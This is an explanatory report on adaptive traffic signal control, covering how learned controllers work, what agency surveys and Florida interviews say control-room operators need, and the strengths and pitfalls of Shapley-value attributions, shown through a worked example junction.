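# Explaining adaptive traffic signals to the operators who supervise them

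## How adaptive signals work and who supervises them

Adaptive traffic signals change their timings in real time based on measured traffic. An ordinary signal follows a schedule that an engineer wrote months or years earlier, or a few simple rules about waiting cars. Adaptive signals help when traffic departs from the pattern the engineer expected, but nobody can look up in advance what the lights will do at 8:10 on a given morning. City staff are still responsible for the lights, which they watch and sometimes overrule.

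### The parts of a timing plan

Engineers divide the traffic at a junction into phases, which are sets of movements that receive green together. For example, left turns from two opposite directions can share a phase because they don't conflict (Hillhouse, 2019, *How Do Traffic Signals Work?*). The cycle is the time needed to run through all the phases. Each phase's share of the cycle is its split, which normally covers the green, the yellow and a short all-red pause. The offset is the delay between a shared reference clock and the start of a junction's main green, and engineers use it to line up greens along a road.

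For example, a 90-second cycle might give the main road a split of 60 seconds and the side road 30. If yellow and all-red take 4 of those 60 seconds, the main road has 56 seconds of green. Drivers at 50 km/h cover about 14 metres a second, so a junction 280 metres further on should start its main-road green 20 seconds after the first.

A detector is a loop, camera or radar that reports vehicles or people to the controller, the computer that runs the signal. The minimum green is the shortest time a phase must stay green. It is a hard limit, meaning the controller cannot break it whatever the traffic. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives 8 to 15 seconds as the usual range for side streets at less important junctions.

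In most systems, a conventional plan defines only three numbers for coordinating junctions (cycle length, offset and split), according to FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, although each junction also has a longer list of local settings.

### From detector to lamp

Suppose a car arrives on the side road of a junction where detectors influence the signal timing, while the main road has green. The glossary of the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a US reference work, defines the equipment and timers involved in the sequence that follows.

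1. The car stops over a wire loop in the road surface, which works as a large metal detector. The detection equipment in a roadside cabinet closes an electrical contact.
2. The controller, in the same cabinet, registers a call, which is a request for service, for the side-road phase. Under "locking" memory the call stays even if the car moves off. Under "non-locking" memory it lapses, so a driver who turns right on red leaves no call behind.
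3. The main road keeps its green for at least the minimum. After that, every vehicle crossing its detector restarts a countdown called the passage time. If the countdown runs out, the phase ends (it "gaps out"). If vehicles keep coming, the phase ends anyway when it reaches its maximum green (it "maxes out").
4. The main road goes to yellow and then all directions show red. Hillhouse's rule of thumb is one second of yellow for every 10 mph of speed limit and about one second of all-red, or 4 seconds on a 30 mph road.
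5. The controller runs on 12 or 24 volts, and it triggers a load switch that sends 120-volt current to the side road's green lamp. A separate device, the signal monitor, checks the outputs for conflicts such as two crossing greens.

An adaptive controller mainly changes the third step. The clearance times, the load switch and the monitor do the same job as before, so they still guard against a learned controller showing green to everyone at once.

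The conventional version of that third step is also easy to explain. If an operator asks why the main road lost its green, the answer is that it gapped out or maxed out, and each of these depends on a setting that an engineer can change.

### Fixed-time, vehicle-actuated and adaptive control

Fixed-time control uses no detectors. Every interval has a preset length, though FHWA notes that most such signals store several plans, with different cycles, splits and offsets for different periods of the day. In vehicle-actuated control, as in the side-road example above, detectors call a phase and extend it within limits that an engineer has set. Many cities combine actuation with a common cycle, so that side roads get green only when somebody is waiting but the main-road greens stay coordinated.

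The *Signal Timing Manual* defines adaptive control as an advanced system that does not run on time-of-day plans. Two established examples, SCOOT (Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique) and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), date from the late twentieth century. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, describes them as continuously adjusting timings from aggregated traffic flows. He reports that they improve travel times by up to 10–20% when properly calibrated, but require extensive sensors, central computing and recurring human supervision.

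A 2010 National Academies survey drew responses from 45 agencies, mostly in North America, and found 15 deployments of each system. Almost every installation of 50 or more junctions used one or the other. Few agencies in continental Europe took part, so these figures do not represent worldwide market shares.

According to the same survey, many studies show gains when an adaptive system replaces old fixed-time signals, but the gain over well-tuned, coordinated actuated control is not always as clear. About three quarters of the agencies had used coordinated actuated control on at least part of their network before adopting an adaptive system. A percentage improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the adaptive system replaced.

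### Reinforcement learning, and an example junction

SCOOT and SCATS follow procedures that people designed, whereas reinforcement learning software learns its own control rule by trial and error, nearly always in a traffic simulator first.

- The **state** is what the controller observes at a given moment, such as queue lengths and waiting times.
- The **action** is what it does next, for example keeping the current phase or switching to another.
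- The **reward** is a number that scores the result. Designers often build it from delay, throughput or queue length.
- The **policy** is the learned rule that maps the state to the action.

Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total of present and future rewards. That total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy can therefore make a queue slightly worse now to make it better a minute later, but a person looking at the junction now sees only the worse queue.

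Alsaqabi trained a controller of this kind for a single junction, using hourly traffic counts from Kuwait. In simulation, average delay was 46% lower than under fixed-time control and 34% lower than under actuated control. The second comparison is more informative because the agencies in the survey were already running actuated control.

The example junction in this report has two phases, one for the main road and one for the side road. The controller must choose which gets green next. All the junction's numbers are invented.

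| | Vehicles queued | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 12 | 10 seconds |
| Side road | 4 | 60 seconds |

The state is these four numbers, and the action is a choice between two phases. If the reward is minus the number of queued vehicles, the junction currently scores −16, and giving green to the main road looks better because more cars can leave. If the reward is minus the longest wait, the junction scores −60, and giving green to the side road looks better. A policy trained on either reward could do exactly what its designer wanted and still look broken to an operator who had the other goal in mind.

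Such a policy is harder to read than a timing plan, mostly because it is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose weights come from training. Even a small network for the example junction, with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs, has 4,610 adjustable numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule like "serve the side road after 60 seconds". An engineer can enter any state and see which phase the policy chooses, but can't tell from reading the numbers how it will behave in traffic that nobody has tried, or which number to change after a bad choice. SCOOT is between the two in readability, since it still works with splits, cycles and offsets that an engineer can compare with the old plan. Some researchers instead have a language model choose the phase and write out its reasoning.

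### What is on the street in 2026

Beijing and Shanghai both run AI-assisted signals on public roads, though what the press describes differs from the textbook controller above.

In Beijing's Chaoyang district, 62 junctions came under "signal-control agents" between June and late August 2026, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). The contractor, Qianfang Technology, describes five software agents for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnostic agent looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event in navigation data, roadside video and road-network data. The optimisation agent generates a timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the junctions. One automatic inspection round takes 15 to 20 minutes.

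So the Chaoyang system produces timing plans, which an engineer can read like any others even if it is unclear how the system arrived at them. The newspaper does not mention reinforcement learning, so its report does not prove that learned policies run Beijing's lights. It reports that average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15%, but does not cite an independent check or say how well tuned the old signals were.

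北京日报's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) describes another arrangement in Beijing besides Chaoyang's, in which the navigation company Amap supplies timing suggestions to the traffic police. Amap's system was at nearly 100 junctions in the city by November.

Shanghai's deployment is much larger. Its police had a congestion model at 360 junctions in January, according to Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua reported more than 1,200 junctions by July in *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (新华社, 2026). 周 (2026) reported more than 1,800 by December in the newspaper Jiefang Daily, in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方*.

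Over the same months, the reported rise in average speed at individual junctions was 12.9% in January, 4.1% in July and 11.9% in December. None of the three reports explains why the figures vary so much. The reports are decent evidence that the system is widespread, but they don't reliably show how much it speeds up traffic.

The December report describes people taking part in signal control. Around the Wujiaochang shopping district, the agent traced a recurring jam to a short stretch of Songhu Road that filled up and blocked the junction behind it. It recommended adjusting the signals along the road together. The traffic police then decided on the control plan, which starts clearing the downstream queue 12 seconds before the upstream junction releases its traffic.

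### Operators, engineers and technicians

Three jobs are easy to confuse here because in a small city one person may do all of them.

An operator watches the signals from the traffic control room during a shift and can intervene. An override is an intervention that replaces or restricts the adaptive controller's decisions. Operators act within minutes, most often at rush hour. In the two Chinese cities, traffic police have done much of this work at the junctions. A veteran Shanghai officer told Xinhua that more than half of his unit used to spend the morning peak at the worst junctions, adjusting the lights by hand.

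A signal engineer configures timings and limits, usually outside live operation. Some changes are small and irregular. FHWA describes staff visiting a problem junction and then adjusting its detector settings, split, offset or pedestrian times, and warns that such fixes do not usually account for neighbouring junctions. Full retiming is much rarer, happening about every 3 to 5 years in the National Academies survey. An adaptive system takes over part of this work, but somebody still has to set the limits it works within.

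A maintenance technician inspects loops, cameras, cabinets and communication lines when an inspection is due and repairs them when they break. This work matters more under adaptive control because a dead loop, which is harmless to a fixed-time signal, can give a learned policy a state in which the side road is empty when it is not. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary on the Chaoyang project in the newspaper Beijing News (新京报), says that the system depends heavily on sensors and network links, so the city needs a plan for people to take over and return quickly to conventional control. The conventional timing plan used in such a case is called the fallback plan.

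Agencies have few staff for this work. More than a quarter of those in the National Academies survey had five or fewer people in signal operations. The survey's staffing chart lists engineers and technicians for timing, field work and maintenance, but has no separate category for control-room operators. A curve fitted to the survey data, staff ≈ 0.197 × signals^0.67, gives about 20 people for 1,000 signals, covering every role and shift. The fit is loose and the data are old, but the order of magnitude is plausible.

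Suppose two operators are on duty in the control room, each supervising 500 junctions, and each junction has a learned controller that makes a decision every five seconds. That is 720 decisions an hour per junction and 360,000 an hour per operator, or 100 every second. An operator who spent ten seconds on each junction would need 83 minutes to check them all once. Operators can't approve decisions one by one at that rate, so they have to find the few junctions that deserve a closer look. Agencies already complain of having too few people to run and maintain their adaptive systems.

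## What agencies running adaptive signals say operators need

The best evidence on what staff struggle with comes from agencies that have run adaptive signals on real streets. Nearly all of it concerns systems like SCOOT and SCATS rather than learned policies. The two main studies also don't separate control-room operators' answers from those of other staff.

### Who answered the 2010 survey

The National Academies survey, published as Synthesis 403 of the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, went to 42 North American agencies with adaptive signals and to several dozen places elsewhere. Thirty-four of the 42 replied (81%), as did 11 agencies in other countries. They filled in a web questionnaire over three to four months. Its questions were multiple-choice where the author could predict the range of replies and open-ended otherwise.

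The 81% response rate is high, so the results probably represent North American agencies at the time fairly well. The replies from abroad are much less representative. The survey also included some agencies that had shut their systems down, so it didn't only reach satisfied customers. A few respondents had already left the agency they answered for, and the list of participants includes consulting firms.

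### The "black box" complaint

Asked an open-ended question about surprises after installation, many agencies said they were pleased with how well the signals followed changing traffic. The National Academies list of unwelcome surprises includes "Black box—difficult to explain signal operation", a steep learning curve, a system more complicated than the agency had been told, and recurring phase skipping, where a phase misses its turn. The list has no counts, so it's unclear how many agencies made the black-box complaint. It was about systems like SCOOT and SCATS, so the problem isn't confined to neural networks.

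Forty-four survey respondents also answered a multiple-choice question on how hard the working principles were to understand. Eight of them (18%) chose "difficult", 20 chose "OK", 13 "easy" and 3 "very easy". The author concludes that most users consider the principles easy, which is generous, given that "OK" was the most common answer.

Even so, the author doubts that users understood the systems as well as they believed. Vendors usually explained the general principles in the first days of a deployment and then taught only everyday operation. Agencies often hired the vendor or a consultant for harder tasks, such as adding a junction, so their own staff rarely did this work. Some agencies also described problems that suggested a lack of basic knowledge. Drivers on side roads waited too long because the main road got more green time than it needed, or the system performed badly around roadworks.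 The author took these problems as signs that nobody had adjusted the settings when conditions changed.

Nobody tested the respondents' knowledge, so this gap is the author's judgement. It is plausible, and it means that asking operators whether they understand a controller is a poor way to find out.

### Training, staffing and detectors

In the National Academies survey, vendors spent an average of about 25 person-days on initial training. Some agencies got only a few days, while others could consult the vendor for three or four months. About 77% of respondents thought their training was adequate. The author estimates that a traffic engineer needs four to six months to get a general understanding of an adaptive system and an experienced signal-timing engineer needs about two months, though becoming proficient can take years.

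Staffing looks like a bigger problem than training. About 60% of agencies said they had too few people to operate and maintain the system to its full potential, and about 63% said their annual budget was too small to do so. About 56% found adaptive signals more demanding to operate than conventional ones, while 21% found them less demanding. The author warns of a "hibernating mode", in which an agency without expertise leaves the system running while its performance slowly declines. Operators could miss this decline because no single bad decision would reveal it.

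Most agencies (65%) found detection the hardest component to maintain. Communications came next at 30%, followed by hardware and software at 11% each. One agency reported that it couldn't identify a failed camera unless somebody monitored the junction constantly.

Roadworks cause different problems. Contractors tear up detectors, diversions route drivers around them, or a lane closes and the system classifies its working detector as broken and switches to a "safe mode". From the control room, all three can look like an approach with no traffic. They need different responses, though, because only the torn-up detectors need repair.

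### Why some agencies switched their systems off

The few agencies that had turned off an adaptive system didn't justify the decision in detail. The National Academies list of major factors is short:

- a poor detector layout and other operational problems
- budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction that removed many detectors, all at once
- operational problems that led one agency to return most of its signals to coordinated actuated control
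- incompatibility with ramp metering, the signals that control entry to a motorway
- no operational benefit, together with hardware and software faults.

The listed reasons don't include opacity. It could still have contributed, because an agency that can't work out why drivers on a side road keep waiting might report "operational problems". But nothing in the survey shows that this happened, and the direct evidence points to detectors, money and staff.

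About 73% of agencies said they would install the same system again, including roughly 90% of those with 50 or more adaptive junctions but only 47% of those with fewer. The most common reasons against were operating and maintenance costs (six mentions) and a lack of in-house expertise (four). Better explanations might reduce the expertise an agency needs, but they won't repair faulty loop detectors.

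Some agencies said that in hindsight they would have sought support from operational staff as well as from the steering committee, and involved local staff much earlier. Others would have added cameras for monitoring.

### What FHWA advises agencies to specify

An agency buying an adaptive system can start from FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* (2012), a collection of sample statements that staff edit to suit their own roads. Each statement of what the "system operator" needs comes with requirements for the supplier. The term covers signal engineers too, since FHWA's operator also sets minimum greens and phase sequences. The samples are advice about what to buy, so they are weaker evidence than a study of operators at work. The main needs for supervision are these:

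- Monitoring: staff can watch and control adaptive operation from the control room, and if the agency wishes also from roadside cabinets, maintenance vehicles or the internet.
- Logging: the system records the time of every vehicle and pedestrian call, the start and end of every phase, and every signal change that the adaptive software ordered.
- Alarms: the system alerts named recipients when a detector, a communications link or the adaptive processor fails, and keeps a permanent, searchable record of failures.
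- Reporting: the system stores the traffic measurements it used, reports how far detector faults affect them, and lets staff compare one hour, day or week with another.

In one of its 2012 reporting requirements, FHWA asked suppliers for records that are "suitable to provide explanations of system behavior" to residents and elected officials, and that help staff trace faults. It didn't define what would count as suitable.

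FHWA also wants the system to report the traffic conditions on which it bases its signal changes, along with the intermediate values that depend on its calibration. For a system like SCOOT, an engineer could use these to reconstruct much of a decision. For a neural network, the same request is nearly useless. A supplier could arguably satisfy its wording by logging the output of all 128 hidden units in the network described earlier for the example junction at every decision, but the log would not help anyone understand why the side road waited.

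All seven of the reporting needs concern the past or the present. None asks for a forecast of what the system will do next.

FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (2019) covers the software that a control room uses to manage all its signals, adaptive or not. In the system it describes, several operators can view the same junction at once, but only one can edit its settings. Each operator can select a group of junctions to monitor, and the system shows who is logged in. Managers, operators and maintenance staff have separate privileges. These rules matter for explanation because a strange timing may be the result of a colleague's change, and an operator who doesn't know that could spend a long time looking for the cause inside the controller.

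### What Florida's signal staff reported

Florida's transportation department installed adaptive signals on eight corridors. Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues (2019), in *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida*, measured traffic before and after the installation and interviewed staff at the seven agencies involved. The staff received about 40 questions in advance about their previous signals, their experience with the adaptive system, its costs and institutional problems. All eight corridors had run coordinated actuated control before, although one had gone eight years without retiming.

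| Agency | Training days | Main difficulty | What happens at failure | Months until complaints returned to normal | Staff satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville | 1 | Communication | Nothing | 12 | 3 |
| DeLand | 10 | Camera detection | Time-of-day plans | 0.5 | 5 |
| Manatee | 5 | Detection | Time-of-day plans | 1 | 4 |
| Sarasota | 2 | Detection and communication | Time-of-day plans | 1 | 4 |
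| Bartow | 5 | Public perception | Other | 6 | 3 |
| Bay County | 5 | Camera detection | Other | 0 | 5 |
| Pinellas | 5 | Camera detection | Green times from historic data | 1 | 5 |

Five of the seven agencies named detection as a main difficulty, which matches the older survey. Responses to detector failure varied a lot. The questionnaire listed an alarm to operators and a switch to time-of-day plans as possible responses, but Gainesville's engineer answered "Nothing". An operator who moved there from DeLand would have been wrong to assume that a failed detector would trigger the fallback plan.

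Elefteriadou and colleagues recommend at least five days of training, partly because staff with more training tended to be more satisfied. The correlation in the table works out to about 0.6, which could easily be chance with seven agencies. Gainesville had the least training, four hours for each of eight employees, but its corridor was also congested, with 12 signals in 1.45 miles. The system made traffic worse there and the city removed it, which more training might not have prevented.

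Complaints lasted longest in Gainesville and Bartow, the two places where the researchers say operations deteriorated. Residents there had a real problem that a good explanation would not have solved. In Sarasota and Bay County, people at first found it hard to adjust to signals that behaved differently from the old ones. An explanation might help in such cases.

A resident's complaint that a side-street queue has got longer is harder to deal with, because it may well be right even when every detector works and the system is doing what its designers intended. Across the corridors, travel time fell by 9.4% on average and queues on the main roads by 15.6%, but queues on the side streets grew by 17%. The number of vehicles getting through from the side streets hardly changed.

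The interview questions didn't cover whether staff could tell why the system had made a particular choice, so the absence of the phrase "black box" from the Florida findings is weak evidence that opacity didn't bother anyone.

### The questions an operator has to answer

The table below turns this evidence into questions for an operator on shift. Rows marked "reported" cover problems that agencies described or needs that FHWA listed, and rows marked "inferred" are judgements about what the job requires. All the times are also inferred, because neither the survey nor the interviews measured how long operators have.

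| Question | Task | Time available | Information that would answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a detector faulty? | Send a technician and decide whether adaptive control can continue | A few minutes at rush hour | An alarm naming the detector, when it last registered a vehicle, and a camera view for comparison | Reported: National Academies, Elefteriadou and colleagues, FHWA |
| Is the junction still under adaptive control? | Establish what is running before reacting to it | Under a minute | The current mode, and when and why it last changed | Inferred from the varied failure responses in Florida |
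| Did a colleague cause this? | Avoid two people working against each other | Under a minute | Recent manual commands, with names and times | Inferred from FHWA's rules on shared access |
| Why was a movement skipped? | Tell a fault from a permitted skip | One or two cycles, about 2 to 4 minutes | Whether the controller registered a call, whether the settings allow a skip, and what ran instead | Reported: National Academies |
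| What will the system do next? | Decide whether to wait or intervene | Seconds | The next phase, and when the waiting movement should get green | Inferred |
| Is this long queue a fault or a trade-off? | Decide whether to intervene or refer it to an engineer | Several minutes | The goal set for the road, queues on the other approaches, and detector status | Inferred from the longer side-street queues in Florida |
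| What should a complaining resident be told? | Reply, and pass on any real fault | Hours or days | The log for the time in question, the usual wait at that hour, and a reason in plain words | Reported: FHWA, Elefteriadou and colleagues |
| Has performance declined? | Ask an engineer to review the settings | Weeks | Signal performance measures over time, and a record of roadworks and faults | Reported: National Academies |

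The times depend heavily on the junction. Suppose the side-road detector at the example junction fails while 4 cars are waiting, another car arrives every 15 seconds, and the controller never serves the road because it appears empty. After nine minutes there are 40 cars. At 7 metres each, they form a 280-metre queue, enough to block a junction that far back. A rule that every waiting movement must get green within some maximum time won't help if the controller applies it only when it detects demand. FHWA leaves each agency to set how many minutes the system may take to raise an alarm after it detects the failure, and ten would be too long for this junction.

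Skipped movements are harder to diagnose because they can have several causes. The detector may have missed the car, an engineer may have allowed the system to omit the phase in light traffic, or the adaptive software may have caused the skip. In Pinellas County, an earlier system called OPAC changed cycles and offsets so much that it skipped phases, according to Elefteriadou and colleagues. Logs of calls and settings can identify a missed car or a permitted omission. If a learned policy selected another phase, the log will show the skip but no setting that explains it.

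Operators could answer the questions about detectors, control mode and colleagues without knowing how the policy works. They need to know more about the controller's behaviour to predict its next action or to judge whether a long queue is deliberate. Equipment status should come first on the screen because it is quick to check, and because an explanation of a decision is misleading if the decision relied on a failed detector.

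Operators have more time to look into a resident's complaint, provided the records still exist. One agency in the National Academies survey could retrieve data from only the previous seven days, so it could not have checked a complaint about a long wait nine days earlier.

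## The case for showing which inputs drove a decision

Attribution is one way to explain why a learned controller skipped the side road. It divides credit for a single decision among the controller's inputs. For example, it might show that the main-road queue counted strongly towards giving the main road a green light, while the side-road queue counted weakly against it.

The argument for attribution is that operators can already see the road through cameras and detector readings, and many know their junctions well. If the display names the queues or detectors behind a decision, an operator can compare them with the camera picture and judge whether the controller acted on real traffic, without needing any knowledge of neural networks.

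Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, argue that learned controllers need explanations before they can move to real roads, especially where the phases are complicated. Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, say that the lack of explanations has limited the controllers' use on real roads. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) makes a similar case for industrial compressed air, and recommends tracing single decisions to the inputs that drove them when checking unusual cases and debugging.

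### How Shapley values divide the credit

Most attribution work on signals uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the controller's preference for a phase is the winnings. Add the inputs one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the preference when it joins. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

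φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the preference when the controller has only the inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The values always add up to the difference between the preference with all inputs and with none. An input that never changes the preference gets zero, and two inputs with identical effects get equal credit. Defenders care about these guarantees because simpler methods, such as removing one input and recording the change, can leave part of the preference unexplained.

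The exact calculation needs the preference for every possible group of inputs. Four inputs form only 16 groups, but *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) used 21 inputs for one simulated junction, which form more than two million. In practice, developers use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a 2017 method that usually estimates the values. One common version tries a sample of the groups and fits a linear model to the results, so the bars on an operator's screen may contain some estimation error.

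### The example junction

The example junction has 12 cars queued on the main road and 4 on the side road. The preference is the controller's score for main-road green minus its score for side-road green, so the main road gets green when the preference is positive. To keep the arithmetic short, we hold the two waiting times fixed and divide credit only between the queues.

Suppose the preference is 0 with neither queue, 6 with the main-road queue alone, −2 with the side-road queue alone and 5 with both.

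| Order | Credit to main-road queue | Credit to side-road queue |
|---|---|---|
| Main road joins first | 6 − 0 = 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Side road joins first | 5 − (−2) = 7 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The two attributions sum to 5, the actual preference. The queues' separate effects add up to 4, and their interaction adds 1. The Shapley rule splits that 1 equally, so the main-road queue's attribution is greater than the 6 it produced alone.

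An operator could conclude that the main-road queue favoured main-road green and that the side-road queue counted against it, but not enough to change the decision. If the camera also shows about 12 cars on the main road and 4 on the side road, the controller's readings were sound.

The minus sign is important. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people interpret explanations of AI predictions, distinguishes signed attributions from a simpler display that keeps only the supporting scores. The simpler display would show −1.5 as 0, and an operator might think the controller had ignored the side road.

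An operator can't tell from the numbers when the side road will get its turn. If a missing queue means an empty road, one formula that produces all four preferences is m/2 − s/2 + ms/48, where m and s are the numbers of cars on the main road and the side road. Under this formula the side road needs 24 cars to reach a tie, but an operator who reasons that 4 cars on the side road contribute −1.5 might expect 18 to outweigh the main road's 6.5.

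Identifying that switching point would give a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have to change to produce a different decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented.

The operator also can't tell whether the 60-second wait on the side road mattered, because this calculation held it fixed. The values 6.5 and −1.5 don't show that main-road green was the right choice.

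### What researchers have built for signals

Rizzo and colleagues trained a controller for a roundabout with 11 phases, with lights at the entries and on the circulating lanes. They used real traffic data but had not deployed the controller on the street. They compared its phase preferences with the traffic and then used SHAP to estimate how each detector's state affected the selected phase. They concluded that the method gave meaningful explanations in terms of traffic volumes and occupied lanes.

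*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021), a study of vehicle speed control, reports that the roundabout work left open the problems of overfitting, where a controller learns quirks of its training traffic, and unintuitive explanations. The second is a drawback for a method whose main attraction is that operators can check it quickly.

Schreiber and colleagues applied SHAP to a controller trained by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each available phase. Their method shows how each input affects each phase's score. With four phases, an operator would see four sets of bars and have to subtract one set from another to find out why one phase beat another. The group's code, ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, runs on the traffic simulator CityFlow. The controller cut travel time by 21%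 and waiting time by 28% compared with fixed-time signals, but these gains don't measure whether the explanations work, and fixed-time control is easy to beat.

Another method is to query a record of past decisions. Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation*, simulated a four-way junction with eight movements. They divided each movement's approach into ten cells, and the controller received data on whether each cell held a vehicle. They trained seven controllers, which differed in how many cells they observed, and recorded each one's states and phases over 100 simulations.

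Their software turns each recorded pair of state and phase into a logical statement and joins the statements with "or". It then compiles the result into a compact graph. Compiling is slow but happens only once, and afterward the software can quickly count how many recorded possibilities fit a condition. The likelihood of a phase under that condition is the number that fit both the condition and the phase, divided by the number that fit the condition.

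| Condition | Cells observed per movement | North–south straight | North–south left | East–west straight | East–west left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle going straight from the east, left-turn lane from the east unknown, all others empty | 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| None | 7 | 33.6% | 13.7% | 37.3% | 15.4% |
| Vehicle going straight from the east, in the cell nearest the signal | 7 | 21.4% | 11.7% | 58.2% | 8.0% |

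The percentages are easy to misread. In the first row, the query leaves one yes-or-no input open, so two states fit, and the controller presumably selects a different phase in each. It isn't undecided, because the method assumes that it always makes the same choice in the same state. The counting also appears to give rare traffic patterns the same weight as common ones, so 58.2% is not the share of time that the east–west road gets green.

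An operator could find such queries more natural than SHAP bars, since a query can also start from a phase and return the traffic that usually precedes it. But the method handles only discrete inputs, and Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues didn't test it with users.

### MARLens

*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual display for researchers who train controllers for several junctions together. The simulated network was a 2×2 grid with no turning traffic. Each junction's controller took queue lengths as input, and its reward penalised queues and phase changes.

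One view ranks training runs by measures such as queue length and speed loss, and another colours roads by traffic and shows how likely each junction is to give green in each direction. A more detailed view shows the phases over time as coloured bands. It also has a circular diagram with outer bars that show Shapley values and inner ribbons that link junctions that affect one another. Decision trees approximate the rules each controller follows, and a replay window shows the simulated cars.

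The designers asked two professors, three researchers who work with reinforcement learning and a specialist in multi-agent control what they needed, and each later tried the system for about an hour. They found it useful, though the specialist wanted some symbols to look more like a real junction. Ten traffic-engineering students (another passage says 12) watched a 20-minute demonstration, completed three tasks and filled in a questionnaire, on which every question averaged above 5.7 out of 7. These ratings came from people who already knew reinforcement learning, and no control-room operators took part in the study. Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately the students explained a decision.

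An explanation of this system can easily describe the wrong part of the controller. Each junction has an "actor" network that selects the phase from local queues and a "critic" network that scores the actor's choices during training, using information from the whole grid. In one test run, a professor used the critic's decision tree to explain why a junction had favoured west–east traffic when its own queues were similar. But the live decision depended on the actor alone. The critic's tree might suggest how training shaped the actor's choices.

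### More recent work

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) build the explanation into the controller, so nobody has to run SHAP afterwards. Their network uses attention, which weights its inputs before combining them, and produces a table linking phases to the queues and volumes on each approach. They report that, in simulation, the controller led to less delay than rival controllers and its attention weights agreed with traffic-engineering principles.

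That agreement is limited evidence that the explanations are faithful. Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues similarly observe that their answers matched their intuition, but a plausible table may not reflect what produced the decision. If a controller has learned a poor strategy, a good explanation should look wrong to an engineer. Only tests of faithfulness can establish whether an explanation reflects what produced the decision.

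*Shapley value-based congestion attribution* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to trace congestion and set the order in which junctions decide. This helps the controllers coordinate but doesn't explain anything to an operator. Outside traffic, *ReShap* (2026) computes Shapley values for every state in a policy's recorded runs and fits decision trees and regressions to those runs. An engineer could use such a summary to study the policy's general behaviour, which the bars for one decision can't show.

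### The choice of baseline

A neural network can't run with an input missing, so developers must choose a stand-in value, called the baseline. The attributions of 6.5 and −1.5 assume an empty road. Suppose the developers instead use typical rush-hour traffic, with 18 cars on the main road and 4 on the side road, for which the formula gives a preference of 8.5. The current traffic still scores 5, and the main road still gets green. But the main-road queue's attribution is now −3.5 and the side-road queue's is 0, so the display appears to show that the main-road queue counted against giving that road green.

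Both calculations are correct. With the empty-road baseline, the bars show why the controller favours the main road more than it would at an empty junction, and with the rush-hour baseline, they show why it favours that road less than usual.

Defenders can reply that any explanation compares what happened with something else, and that the display can show its baseline beside the bars. This seems right, as long as the baseline suits the operator's question. An empty road is a suitable baseline for asking why the main road got priority, while rush-hour traffic is better for asking whether the decision was unusual for the time of day.

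### Correlated inputs

Queues and waiting times tend to rise together. If the calculation sets the side-road queue to 0 but keeps the 60-second wait, the network's input describes a wait on a road with no queue. Its training data probably never included such a state, so its output could be almost anything, but the calculation still includes that output in the average.

Developers can instead fill in queue lengths that normally accompany a 60-second wait. But an input the policy never uses can then receive credit because it rises and falls with one the policy does use. An operator might send a technician to inspect a loop that has no effect on the signals.

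Duplicate inputs cause another problem. If a loop and a camera both count the main-road queue and the network uses them equally, each gets 3.25 of the 6.5, so the main road looks half as important as it is.

A sensible way to address both problems is to group the measurements from each approach and calculate one attribution for the main road and one for the side road. This is also closer to how operators think about a junction. Engineers would still need the separate values to find out which device has failed.

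### Faulty detectors and hidden traffic

Attribution is most useful when a detector reports cars that aren't there. Suppose 6 cars wait on the main road and a faulty camera reports 16 on an empty side road. By the same formula, with an empty-road baseline, the preference is −3 and the side road gets green. The attributions are 4 for the main-road queue and −7 for the side-road queue, so the largest bar on the screen is for a road that the operator can see is empty.

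The opposite fault is much harder to spot. If the side-road detector fails and reports 0 while 4 cars wait, the attributions are 6 and 0. The zero attribution could mean that the road is empty, the detector has failed or the policy ignores that input. Using normal traffic as the baseline helps a little. If 12 and 4 cars are normal at that hour, the reading of 0 gets an attribution of 1 towards main-road green, so the missing cars show up in the explanation. A detector alarm would still be a clearer warning.

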